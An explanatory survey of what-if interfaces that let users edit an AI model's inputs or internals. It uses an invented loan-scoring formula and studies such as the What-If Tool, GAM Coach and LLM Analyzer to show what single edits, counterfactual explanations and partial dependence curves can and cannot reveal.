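# What-if interfaces: letting users run their own causal experiments on AI models

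## What a what-if interface is and what an edit can show

A what-if interface lets a person change an AI model's input, or something inside the model, and see the new output. The simplest ones are forms with sliders. For example, an applicant refused a loan by a bank's software can raise the income slider to find the point at which the software would accept the application. Other tools let a researcher switch off part of a neural network while it processes a sentence or a photograph. These interfaces are appealing because models now sort borrowers, patients and job seekers by rules that no person wrote out, and people usually learn about an unfamiliar device by trying things. It is harder to say whether experimenting gives them truer beliefs than a ready-made explanation would, and some of the difficulty arises even with a single edit.

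A model, for this purpose, is a procedure that turns an input into an output. The input describes a case, and each item in the description is a feature. The output may be a number, a label such as "refuse", or a piece of text. In most models of interest a training program has set the numbers in the procedure so that the outputs fit a large stock of past cases, and the result can be too tangled for anyone to read. An invented loan model, small enough to check by hand, has most of the same traps. It computes

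score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings × employed

with yearly income and savings in tens of thousands, and "employed" equal to 1 for an applicant with a job and 0 for one without. A score of 3 or more means acceptance. The application form also asks for a postcode, which appears nowhere in the formula. The user sees the form and the result, never the formula.

The bank could instead give applicants a static explanation that they cannot query, such as a bar chart of the features that count most in the model. *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues, 2019) calls this passive observation and contrasts it with interactive observation, where the user changes inputs or internal values to test a hunch about the model. The paper has a separate category for tools that let the user override a step in the model's processing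 to get a better result, for instance by choosing which words of a document a summarising program should treat as important. A user can make the same edit in both kinds of interactive tool, so the difference between them is whether the user wants to learn about the model or get a better result from it.

### Watching cases and changing them

Suppose the bank publishes its past decisions, and they show that most applicants from northern postcodes got loans and most from southern postcodes did not. Postcode looks like a powerful feature in these records because northerners in this town earn more. But if a user changes one southern applicant's postcode to a northern one and leaves everything else alone, the score does not change.

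That change is a probe, meaning one alteration that a user makes to see how the model responds. (Interpretability researchers also use the word for a small classifier trained on a network's internals.) The change is also an intervention, meaning that it sets one quantity to a chosen value and leaves the rest alone. A user cannot do this with the published records, because the northerners in them differ from the southerners in income as well as address.

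"Leaves the rest alone" can mean more than one thing, though. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a tool built around a diagram of arrows from causes to effects. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's idea that setting a variable by hand deletes the arrows leading into it. In the paper's housing example, property tax depends partly on how close an area is to a highway. Once the user sets the tax to 300, the arrows into it blur on the screen and moving the highway dial no longer affects it. If the user cancels the setting, the tax depends on its causes again.

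An ordinary loan form doesn't show how its inputs affect one another. For example, an applicant with a job, an income of 4 and savings of 5 might score 3.5. Setting "employed" to 0 lowers her score to 2.0. But people who lose a job usually lose income too, and if her income also fell to 1, her score would be 0.5. The 2.0 shows how the model responds to a change in employment alone, while the 0.5 estimates her score after actually losing her job, assuming that drop in income. Sliders that move one at a time give only the first kind of figure, and a user who wanted the second may not notice.

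### Three places to make a change

Most what-if interfaces let the user change the input itself. For example, the slider tool in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses no explanation algorithm and relies on users' expertise about their own circumstances. Users change one feature at a time, and each new case becomes the starting point for the next change.

Other tools do the searching for the user. They compute a counterfactual explanation, which is an example of a small change to the input that would alter the model's output. In a typical example from *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022), the system would have offered Tom a loan if his salary had been at least £30,000. The participant instructions in *iFlip* (2026), a study of counterfactual examples for text, define a counterfactual as the smallest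 change that makes the model give a different prediction. In their example, changing "boring" to "great" in a film review changes the predicted sentiment from negative to positive. The instructions also caution that the new label is the model's prediction and may not be the true label.

Finding the "smallest" change requires a way to compare changes to different features. Take an applicant with no job, an income of 4 (from rents, say) and savings of 5. Her score is 2.0, so she is refused. Raising her income to 6 would bring the score to exactly 3, just enough for approval, and finding a job would bring it above 3. The loan model doesn't determine whether an extra 20,000 a year is a bigger change than a job, so whoever writes the search program has to decide or leave it to the user. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) let some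 participants weight the features and exclude some from the search. If our applicant excludes employment, the program returns an income of 6. If she excludes income, it returns a job. If she excludes both, it finds nothing, because no amount of savings would get her approved. These settings don't change her application or the model. She is choosing which ready-made examples to see rather than testing a change of her own, so a tool that offers only these settings is a borderline case of a what-if interface.

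The third place is inside the model. Before adding up the score, the loan program computes the product 0.3 × savings × employed, which is 0 for this applicant. A programmer could overwrite that 0 with 1.5 without changing the application form, and the score would become 3.5. A neural network has a great many of these intermediate numbers, called activations, and computes them anew for each input. The programmer knows what the product stands for, but most activations have no labels, so a user who changes one may see a clear effect and have little idea what they changed.

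### What one edit settles

Go back to the applicant with no job, whose score is 2.0. She wonders whether saving more would help, doubles her savings from 5 to 10, and the score stays at 2.0. She concludes that savings never matter to this bank. Then she sets "employed" to 1, with savings back at 5, and gets 3.5, an acceptance. If she now cuts savings from 5 to 3, the score drops to 2.9 and the refusal returns. These are the scores with income fixed at 4:

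| | Savings 3 | Savings 5 | Savings 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job | 2.0 (refuse) | 2.0 (refuse) | 2.0 (refuse) |
| Job | 2.9 (refuse) | 3.5 (accept) | 5.0 (accept) |

Her first probe correctly showed that raising savings from 5 to 10 makes no difference for an applicant with this income and no job, and later results don't change that. Her mistake was to say "never", because an edit shows only what the model does at the two points it compares. Any claim about the rest of the table is a guess.

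Savings and employment interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Each extra 10,000 in savings adds 0.3 × employed to the score: 0.3 for people with jobs, nothing for people without. Income does not interact with anything, so the 0.5 that an extra 10,000 of income adds is the same for every applicant, and one probe of the score is enough to find it. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe a class of learned models that keeps the two sorts of effect apart:

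y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum has one term for each feature, which analysts can draw as a curve, and the second has terms for pairs of features, which they can draw as heat maps. The loan model fits this form, with one term for income and one for the pair of savings and employment. A real model of this class, which predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia, has a term for the pair of age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, it predicts a higher risk for the younger ones. The term for age alone raises the predicted risk in later life, so a user who tried only patients without cancer would be misled about how being young affects the risk for patients with cancer.

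Whether a user finds an interaction between features can depend on whether they reset the form between changes. Someone who changes savings, resets, changes employment and resets again will find that savings do nothing and a job adds 1.5. Both findings are correct, but they miss the interaction. Someone who leaves "employed" at 1 and then moves savings will find it. So users can find interactions even with sliders that change one feature at a time, as long as the changes accumulate. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A form with 15 features has 15 single changes to try and 105 pairs, and users would also have to decide how far to move each slider and whether to test three features together.

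The display can also hide effects. If the unemployed applicant raises her income from 4 to 5, her score rises to 2.5. An interface that shows only "accept" or "refuse" will show "refuse" both times, and she may conclude that income doesn't matter, even though another 10,000 would get her the loan.

A single counterfactual example has a related weakness. If an applicant with a job, an income of 4 and savings of 3 is told that she would get the loan with savings of 5, she still does not know that 4 would be enough (the threshold is about 3.3). A range would tell her more. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ranges help. Its 236 participants estimated house prices while seeing an AI model's prediction, along with either no explanation, scores for how much each feature mattered, single counterfactuals or ranges. Only the group with ranges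 made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation. The group with single counterfactuals also made smaller errors, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079), and the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The paper counts the gain as better understanding of the model, which seems generous, since the task was to estimate the true price. When participants had to predict the model's output for a new house, none of the explanations made a significant difference.

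Sliders also let users create unrealistic applicants. If a user sets "employed" to 1, income to 0 and savings to 10, the loan model accepts with a score of exactly 3, but hardly anyone works full-time for nothing with 100,000 in the bank. The result is correct for the formula but close to useless as a guide to the bank's actual decisions. The problem is worse with a learned model. Its training data includes few or no such people, so training has done little to make its output for them sensible, and the user may mistake a quirk in that output for how the model treats ordinary applicants. For this reason, Hoque and Mueller added a "realism meter" to their tool, which compares the user's settings with combinations in the data and rates them from rare to common. Users can still try rare combinations, which seems right, since an auditor looking for faults may want exactly those.

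People do draw conclusions that go beyond the true but limited facts they have about a model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts disease risk. One was a picture of how the prediction for a single patient changes as two features vary and the other five stay fixed, which amounts to plotting many edits at once. When asked to judge a statement about what the picture showed, 85% of participants answered correctly. They then judged whether the two features in it were the most influential of all seven. The picture doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer was "cannot infer", but most people chose one of the other two options. They did somewhat better on a matching question about a counterfactual explanation,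 where 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Participants did not choose the edits themselves, so the study doesn't show whether people who do would be more aware of what they hadn't tried or just as quick to generalise.

### Facts about the model and facts about the world

A causal belief about a model is a belief about which changes would alter its output. People easily confuse it with a belief about causes in the world, partly because the same sentence can express both. If a model scores university applicants, a user can edit one applicant's grade to confirm that a higher grade raises the score, but no number of edits would support the claim that higher grades cause students to succeed. The same habits might produce both the grades and the success, in which case raising a student's grades by other means would do little for her.

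The best-known example comes from the pneumonia model. If a user changes a patient's asthma from "no" to "yes", the predicted risk of death goes down. A user who reports this has understood the model correctly, but the relationship is medically backwards. Weld and Bansal report the likely reason. Patients with asthma tend to get prompt and aggressive treatment for lung problems, so more of them survived, and the data contained no feature for the treatment. A doctor who took this result as a medical fact might send home the patients who most needed care.

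Tešić and Hahn measured how readily people make this mistake. In their first experiment, 93 participants advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some read that an AI system predicted he earned less than £30,000. Others also read a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. A control group read nothing about AI. Those who read the explanations were more willing to recommend that Tom act on the factors. But they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than people who saw only the system's prediction did, so the explanations seem to have changed beliefs specifically about what causes a higher or lower salary. The effect was small, and it did not appear for education or for working in the public or private sector, which people already thought affected salary.

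A second experiment, with 271 people, found the effect again. It also tested a remedy, a short note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that neither the factors nor the explanations show what causes a higher salary. With the note, recommendations fell back to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction. Both experiments used fixed sentences as explanations, so they don't directly test what happens when people run their own edits. But a user who ticks "office plant" and watches the predicted salary go up gets the same information more vividly, and is probably at least as tempted to treat the plant as a cause of higher salary.

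The confusion also runs the other way. People can answer questions about a model from what they know of the world, which spoils measurements of how well they understand the model. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether people understood a model for graduate admissions. Nearly everyone will say that a higher grade average helps an applicant's chances, including people who have never seen the model, so the right answer isn't evidence that they learned anything about it. The researchers therefore hid the names of some features and asked questions that common sense couldn't answer, such as what happens when "Unnamed Attribute 1" goes from 40 to 70. This caused some suspicion, and one participant objected that the "mystery variables" carried a lot of weight.

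### What it means to understand a model

One common test of whether a person understands a model is simulation accuracy, the share of new inputs for which they correctly predict the model's output. Weld and Bansal propose a what-if test instead, under which a person understands a model to the extent that they know which features drive its output and can predict how changing a feature would change that output. (Their formal version adds that the person should be able to modify the model's response reliably, which is more a matter of control.) They point out that anyone who can predict every output can also predict the effect of every change, but the reverse does not hold. For example, someone may know that an extra 10,000 of income adds 0.5 to the loan score without knowing whether the score started at 2 or at 12.

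This definition suits what-if interfaces because a probe reveals exactly what the user is supposed to understand. By this definition, the applicant who decided that savings never matter has understood part of the model. She can correctly predict what more savings would do for her today, but she would be wrong about what they would do once she found work. A fair test has to include questions about cases the user never tried.

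Cheng and colleagues turned the definition into a twelve-question quiz. Three questions concerned the unnamed attributes. Four asked which of several changes would help an applicant most, such as 15 more points on the verbal or on the quantitative part of an entrance exam. Five asked what the model would decide on a whole application, or which of three applicants was most likely to get in. Objective understanding is the score on such a quiz. Subjective understanding is how well people say they understand the model. In this study, participants rated their agreement with "I understand the admission algorithm" on a seven-point scale.

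Researchers have to measure actual and reported understanding separately because either can be higher without the other. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, some of the 199 participants saw a chart of how the weighted features added up to the decision. They got about one more question right than people without the chart, but their reported understanding was not measurably higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart exposed how complicated the model was, so people felt they knew less than they did. Kölmel and colleagues found the opposite pattern among 64 people: the group with no control over the settings reported the best understanding, but quiz scores did not differ between groups. Röber and colleagues see a similar split in earlier research on single counterfactual examples, where people's own ratings consistently favour the examples but objective tests give mixed results.

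In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who read too much into an explanation were generally surer of their answers than people who saw its limits, although the gap was statistically clear for only two of the four kinds of explanation. This matters more when users run their own tests, because they also decide when to stop. The applicant who doubled her savings and saw nothing change was sure of her answer and had no particular reason to try the employment switch.

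## Tools for editing inputs, and what reports of their use show

The invented loan applicant learned about savings and jobs by trying one combination at a time. Some what-if tools speed this up by running a whole series of edits and drawing the results as a curve, and others search for an edit that would change the output. Most of them only need to send the model inputs and read its outputs, without access to its internals. Nearly all the evidence about these tools comes from the people who built them, in the form of case studies, interviews and ratings. This evidence shows a good deal about whether people can use the tools and find faults in models with them, but very little about whether users' beliefs about the models become more accurate.

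### Drawing many edits as one curve

*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) introduced Prospector, a tool for data scientists who predict diabetes from medical records. The screen lists a patient's features, each as a bar with a handle at the patient's current value. When the user drags a handle, the predicted risk changes at once. Colours along each bar show the predicted risk at other values. If the user picks a value that the tool treats as impossible, the handle snaps back to the last possible value.

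Slides by one of the designers, Perer, in *Data-Driven Healthcare*, show a patient with a body mass index of 22, a glucose level of 160 and a predicted risk of 0.95. With an index of 20 and a glucose level of 140, the predicted risk is 0.45. The example changes both values at once, so it doesn't show which change lowered the predicted risk or whether either would have been enough alone.

Prospector also draws a curve called partial dependence, which is the model's average prediction when every case in the data gets the same value of one feature. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

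PD(v) = (1/N) × Σᵢ pred(xᵢ with feature f set to v)

Here N is the number of cases, xᵢ is one of them and pred is the model. Perer's slides give an example with eight patients. The computer sets every patient's body mass index to 30, keeps their other values the same and runs the model on each patient. The model predicts that seven of the eight are sick, so the height of the curve at 30 is 7/8. Repeating this at 15, 20, 25 and 35 gives the other points.

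An average like this can be wrong for every individual. For example, two loan applicants both have incomes of 4, but only the first has a job. If savings go from 0 to 10, the first applicant's score rises from 2 to 5 and the second's stays at 2. The partial dependence curve therefore rises from 2 to 3.5, or 0.15 for every 10,000 saved, but the first applicant gains 0.3 per 10,000 and the second gains nothing.

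The curves are good at revealing oddities, though. In one diabetes model, the analysts expected risk to rise with glucose, but the curve dipped at the average glucose level. A histogram under the curve showed that most patients had exactly that value. Most of the patients at that value had no glucose result, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the average. Someone who dragged a patient's glucose to the average would have seen the predicted risk fall, and could easily have mistaken this for a finding about blood sugar.

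### Editing a case and finding its neighbour

Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues built the What-If Tool at Google and described it in *The What-If Tool* (2019). It works with many kinds of model and can compare two models side by side. The user loads a dataset, picks a case, edits its values and reruns the model. The paper's main example uses census records and two models, a neural network and a simple linear model, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year.

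For one person in the records, the neural network's score for "high income" was 0.336, so it predicted a low income. When the user raised the person's capital gain from 3,411 to 20,000, the score rose to 0.991. This suggests that the model associates larger capital gains with higher income.

The tool can also find the most similar person in the data who got the opposite prediction. Here that person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of 0. Raising the original person's capital gain had changed the prediction to high income, yet the similar person had a lower gain and was also predicted to have a high income. Age and hours also differ between the two people, so the comparison isn't an intervention and doesn't show whether the lower gain affected the prediction.

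A third function of the tool plots how a model's prediction for the selected person changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. It can also average these curves over the whole dataset, as Prospector does. The curve showed that the neural network predicts a high income for people with large gains and for people with none, but not for people with small gains. About 90% of the people in the data had a gain of zero, so a zero is weak evidence of anyone's income. A user who stopped after the first edit would have understood the linear model correctly but misunderstood the neural network.

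Even the curve depends on which values the tool tests. By default it tests ten, evenly spaced from the lowest to the highest in the data. Capital gains run up to about 100,000, so the tested values are roughly 11,000 apart, and a dip around 3,411 could fall between two of them. Users can set a narrower range, but they need some reason to suspect that the default is missing something.

To find the most similar person, the tool needs a measure of distance between two cases, x and z. The default is

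distance(x, z) = Σ |xⱼ − zⱼ| / σⱼ + Σ pₖ

The first sum adds the differences in the numeric features, each divided by σⱼ, the feature's standard deviation (how much it varies in the data). The second sum adds pₖ for each categorical feature on which the two cases differ, such as having a job or not, where pₖ is the probability that two cases drawn from the data would have the same value for that feature. Users can switch to a version that squares the differences before adding them, as the formula for straight-line distance does.

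This rule determines whether an extra 20,000 a year counts as a bigger change than a job, which the loan model left open. Suppose the applicant has no job, an income of 4 and savings of 5, and the bank's records include two accepted people who are otherwise like her, the first with an income of 6 and no job, and the second with an income of 4 and a job. If the standard deviation of income is 2, the first is at a distance of 1. If 80% of people in the records have jobs, two random people match on employment with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the second is at a distance of 0.68 and the tool will show the applicant that person. In a town where incomes varied twice as much, the first would be at a distance of 0.5 and the tool would show her that person instead, even though the loan model would be the same.

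The choice of distance probably mattered in one of the team's own case studies. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on more than 150,000 records of stops by the Boston police to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person stopped. As the students expected, age, gender and race mattered. But for many records, the nearest case with the opposite prediction differed only in the officer involved, apart from date and time. The students concluded that the officer was the most important feature.

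The students were right that the officer mattered to their model, since changing the officer was enough to flip many predictions. Ranking the officer above race or gender is more doubtful, because the tool's search favours neighbours that differ in the officer, whatever the model does with that information. If 500 officers had each made the same number of stops, two random records would share an officer with probability 0.002, so changing the officer would add only 0.002 to the distance between records. Changing a feature with two values always adds at least 0.5. The students also edited records by hand, especially those with scores close to 0.5. Such edits allow a better comparison of features if the user records how far each one moves the score.

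### Searching under the user's constraints

People already do some of this searching on ordinary websites. Hoque and Mueller interviewed ten people familiar with online services such as credit card approval and insurance, and eight described repeatedly changing their entries to get a better decision. Several research tools automate the search and let the user restrict it.

A widely used program called DiCE (short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) builds several counterfactual examples at once. For a case x and examples c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

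(1/k) Σ loss(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σ distance(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The loss is high when an example fails to get the output the user wants. The second term keeps the examples close to the original case, and the third rewards examples that differ from one another. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms. For two examples at a distance d from each other, diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 when they are identical and 0.75 when d is 1. Without the diversity term, the unemployed applicant might get two nearly identical suggestions, to earn 60,000 or to earn 61,000. The term makes it more likely that one of the suggestions will be to get a job. Users can also fix features or limit their ranges. Kölmel and colleagues built their experiment on this program.

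*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) gives users more control over the search. They can state how hard each feature would be to change, what range they would accept and how many features a plan may alter. The paper describes an earlier tool, ViCE, as generating examples from the continuous features that a user selects. GAM Coach is for people affected by a model's decisions. It works with generalised additive models, which add up separate terms as the pneumonia model does.

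That structure makes an exact search possible. The program divides each feature's range into intervals and works out in advance the cost of moving to each interval and the effect on the score. It then solves

minimise Σ dᵢᵦ vᵢᵦ, subject to Σ gᵢᵦ vᵢᵦ + (gains from pairs) ≥ shortfall

where vᵢᵦ is 1 if the plan moves feature i to interval b and 0 if not, dᵢᵦ is the cost of that move and gᵢᵦ is the score it adds. The shortfall is what the applicant lacks for approval. A plan can move each feature to at most one new interval, and the program also counts what two features add when they change together.

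The loan model shows why the pairs matter. An applicant with no job, an income of 3 and savings of 3 scores 1.5, which leaves her 1.5 short. Suppose she can change her income and savings in steps of 10,000. Each step of income takes 1 unit of effort, each step of savings takes 0.5, and finding a job takes 1.5.

| Plan | Cost | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings to 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | refuse |
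| Find a job | 1.5 | 2.4 | refuse |
| Find a job, savings to 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | accept |
| Income to 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | accept |

The easiest successful plan combines a job with more savings, neither of which would work alone. If she allows only one feature to change, the best plan is to raise her income to 6. She gets the same plan if she says finding a job would be very hard and the program doubles its difficulty score to 3. She would be wrong to infer from the new plan that the bank now gives jobs less weight.

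GAM Coach also shows how each feature affects the score and lets users enter hypothetical values. Wang and colleagues tested it with 41 people from an online work platform, who played loan applicants. The participants rated the tool usable and useful, and liked plans that reflected their preferences more than generic ones. They also noticed counterintuitive patterns in the model and were often puzzled by them. Noticing such patterns is promising, but ratings and logs can't show whether puzzled users found the correct explanation.

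### Changing words instead of sliders

Text has no ready-made controls for varying it. If a user deletes a word, the sentence may stop making sense, and the model's response will then reveal little about how it handles normal sentences. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020) presents a Google tool of the same name, which its developers described that year as under active development. The tool lets users examine single texts or whole datasets and has built-in support for generating edited versions. Users can test for bias, for instance, by changing "he" to "she" and checking whether the output changes.

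*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic tool called LLM Analyzer, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the IEEE VIS visualisation conference in November 2025. It parses the grammar of the user's text and splits the text into pieces that can be removed without breaking the sentence. For example, in "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", "in" and "the neck" have to stay together. The user can merge pieces or supply replacements, such as "in the stomach", and the program then generates a batch of variants. In a test on 5,000 sentences from five fields, about 97% of the variants had no new grammatical errors. A grammatical variant can still describe an odd patient, such as one who is "at 22 weeks gestation" in a text that no longer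 includes the word "pregnant".

A language model's output is usually text, so the user has to define what counts as a change. In LLM Analyzer, the user does this with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response contains the name of a certain drug. Because the output is partly random, the program runs each variant of the input five times and reports how often the answer was yes. A table shows the variants, with feature attributions (scores for how much each piece of text contributed) across the top. The user can group the variants by whether they contain particular pieces to look for interactions between them.

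The paper demonstrates this with an imaginary trainee doctor and an exam question about a pregnant woman with a urinary infection. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had correctly chosen the drug nitrofurantoin. It usually chose the drug again when the text kept both "burning upon urination" and "at 22 weeks gestation", but in 20 variants it did so less than half the time. The trainee then changed 22 weeks to 38, a stage at which doctors should avoid the drug. The model chose it much less often but still chose it sometimes, so the stage of pregnancy affected the answer, though not reliably enough to depend on.

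Five runs is a small sample for this purpose. If the model would choose the drug 70% of the time for some variant, there is still about a one in six chance that it will choose it in two or fewer of five runs. With dozens of variants, some will look like exceptions by chance. The problem is worse for someone who edits a prompt in an ordinary chat window and compares one reply from before the edit with one from after, because the replies might have differed without the edit.

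*Beyond One Output* (2026) proposes an interface to address this problem. It displays many responses together and lets users modify the prompt and see how the whole collection changes. The paper's preliminary research found that practitioners judge a language model by how its responses vary, including the common types and the outliers, but can't read every response. For open-ended writing, comparing collections is much closer to rerunning a loan model than comparing two replies would be.

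*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) presents a tool that turns preferences in a prompt into controls, so that "funny" becomes a slider and a request for a table becomes a switch. Clicking on "funny" highlights the sentences that the setting is supposed to have affected. To test this explanation, a user still has to move the slider and generate the text again, preferably more than once. The tool is mainly meant to produce better text, but the slider could also be used to test what a setting does. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier step, in which a language model turns a plain-language request into the specification for a what-if interface.

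People may try few inputs even when they can type anything. *PatchLens* (2026) compares a new teaching tool with an older one, Transformer Explainer, which shows how a language model processes a sentence. Nine of the 29 people who used Transformer Explainer ran no prompt, which was possible because the tool starts with an example on the screen. The group ran 27 prompts of their own, and 26 of these only added words to the end of that example. The new tool, PatchLens, has 18 prompts in its tutorial, and its users wrote prompts that differed slightly more from the examples. Among people who wrote at least one prompt, the median distance from the nearest example was three tokens (words or parts of words) for PatchLens and one for Transformer Explainer.

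### What designers learned from watching people

The What-If Tool team first hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users needed a trained model and a dataset to start, so most turned out to have some experience with machine learning. The team developed the tool over 15 months, with feedback from four teams and eight individuals at Google, and held workshops after its release. Many users were new to ideas such as partial dependence, so the designers added a lot of documentation inside the tool.

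The team also made one part of the tool less interactive. On the screen for comparing how a model treats different groups, users could move the threshold, which is the score a case needs for a positive decision. At first, every movement of the control rearranged the display of individual cases. Users found the constant changes confusing, and delays added to the confusion, although designers usually consider this kind of instant link good practice. The team replaced the moving cases with tables of correct and incorrect decisions and a standard chart of error rates, which users liked much better. The change affected only that screen, and users could still edit a case and rerun the model. But it suggests that a faster, livelier response is not always easier to learn from, because it is hard to notice the case that matters when many move at once.

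The team's case studies include two bugs that people had missed before they used the tool. In the first, a researcher edited cases by hand and then looked at the curves. The curve for one feature was flat for every case, although the researcher expected that feature to matter. The code had an error that kept the feature from reaching the model. In the second, a software engineer comparing two models that predicted a health measurement noticed that one nearly always predicted higher values. The cause was an error that had swapped the first and last measurements in that model's training data.

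The faulty code confirmed the suspicion in both cases, which makes them stronger evidence than a user's impression of having learned something. They are weaker evidence for the value of running one's own edits, because the first bug was found through a curve that could have been printed on paper, and the second through plots of predictions and training data, with no edits. Case studies also tend to be success stories, and don't record how many people found nothing or left with a false belief that nobody checked. Prospector's main evaluation has the same limits. Five data scientists used it for four months on a model of diabetes in 4,000 patients. A study of that length can show that a tool fits into real work, which a one-hour experiment can't, but there was no similar team working from static charts.

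Ratings have a different weakness, because participants who misread LLM Analyzer's table could still have rated it highly for helping them understand the model. Eight people, seven of them already familiar with methods for explaining models, tried the tool for about an hour. On a five-point scale, they gave it an average of 4.12 for helping them understand the model and 4.62 for exploring what-if questions, but only 3.50 for their confidence in using it. The lowest score for any type of question, 3.62, went to finding out how much of the text could change without changing the answer. One participant said there were too many possibilities to reach a clear conclusion.

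### A study that recorded what people changed

Hoque and Mueller compared what people did with two displays. One was their tool, Outcome-Explorer, reduced for the study to its diagram of causes and effects. The other, called SHAP after the method behind it, had boxes for changing the inputs and two charts of feature attributions. Both made predictions from the same model, so participants could test their own edits with either one.

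The 18 participants were between 19 and 35 and had no expertise in machine learning. Each used both displays, one with housing data and the other with diabetes data, and the researchers varied the order. A task might be to start from an ideal house priced at $35,000 (the housing data is old) and bring the predicted price down to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible.

Some changes in such a task have no effect. For instance, once a user has set property tax by hand, changing a variable that influences the price only through property tax no longer affects the price. Participants made an average of 5.68 of these useless changes with the attribution charts and 3.00 with the diagram, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.02). They also rated their understanding of the model higher with the diagram (6.11 out of 7, compared with 4.34), but their trust in the system did not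 improve.

The diagram did not make participants measurably better at the task as a whole. They made an average of 12.74 changes with the charts and 10.21 with the diagram, but neither this difference nor the difference in time was significant. Hoque and Mueller suggest that people used the diagram to explore the variables that did matter, and so made more changes to those. The averages give this little support, since subtracting the useless changes leaves about 7.1 with the charts and 7.2 with the diagram.

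The variables people change are better evidence of their beliefs than a rating, since someone who knows that a variable has no effect has little reason to change it. But the diagram blurs inactive arrows, so a participant could avoid the variables attached to them by following the visual cue, without understanding why those variables had stopped mattering. The measure also counts some sensible tests as mistakes. Participants using the charts kept changing variables even when they could see an importance score of zero. They wondered whether these variables might start to matter later, or affect the price indirectly through others. Changing them was a reasonable way to find out, but the count doesn't show whether participants believed the answer once they had it.

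## Laboratory experiments on how people learn causes by testing

Psychologists build a small system of lights or switches, let people experiment on it and then ask them how it works. The answers give a better idea of what people concluded from their tests, which a count of their edits does not reveal. The psychologists know the right answers because they built the system, and they can calculate how much each test could have taught. Few of these experiments involved AI, but they separate seeing the result of a change from choosing which change to make, two things that a what-if tool always combines.

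### How much a test can teach

Suppose a box has three lights connected in either a chain or a fork, and a person wants to find out which. In a chain (A→B→C), A turns on B and B turns on C. In a fork (A→B and A→C), A turns on the other two directly. Both structures are equally likely, the links never fail, and no light comes on by itself. The person can switch on one light and see which others come on.

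Switching on A lights the whole box in both the chain and the fork, so it can't distinguish them. Switching on B shows which structure is present, because C then lights up in the chain but stays dark in the fork.

Expected information gain puts a number on this difference. It starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is about a set of hypotheses:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of each hypothesis. Two equally likely hypotheses give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before the test minus the entropy that the person can expect to have after it. Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, write it as

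EIG(a) = H(G) − Σ P(y | a) × H(G | a, y)

where a is the test, G is the set of possible structures and the sum runs over the possible results y. Switching on A has only one possible result, which leaves the entropy at 1 bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Switching on B has two possible results, each with probability ½ and each leaving an entropy of 0, so the gain is 1 bit.

In many experiments the links work only 80% of the time, which makes the contrast less stark:

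| Switch on | Gain if links never fail | Gain if links work 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |
| B | 1 bit | 0.61 bits |
| C | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Switching on A now provides a little information, because B sometimes fails to light. When B fails, C can still come on in the fork but not in the chain. After one test, the best guess about the structure is right 90% of the time if the person switched on B and 58% of the time if they switched on A.

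Switching on one light is sometimes not enough to identify the causal structure. Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink, in *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, compare a chain from A to B to C with the same chain plus a direct link from A to C. If the links never fail, switching on any single light gives the same result in both. The person has to switch on A while holding B off, and if C still comes on, the direct link exists. The number of possible structures without loops also grows quickly, from 25 for three lights to 543 for four and 29,281 for five.

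Expected information gain depends on which hypotheses the person has in mind. Someone who has never thought of the fork has no reason to switch on B and thinks they lose nothing by leaving it off. The formula ranks tests only for a given list of hypotheses, so it can't be used to detect that the right one is missing.

### Watching compared with intervening

The bank's published records made postcode look important when it wasn't. Watching can also fail to show which of two things causes the other. For example, Bramley and colleagues point out that an amoeba found in damaged stomachs might cause the damage or might grow because of the damage.

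Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, asked people in three tasks to work out what caused what. Participants could tell competing causal structures apart to some degree just by watching, but did substantially better when they could intervene and see the effects.

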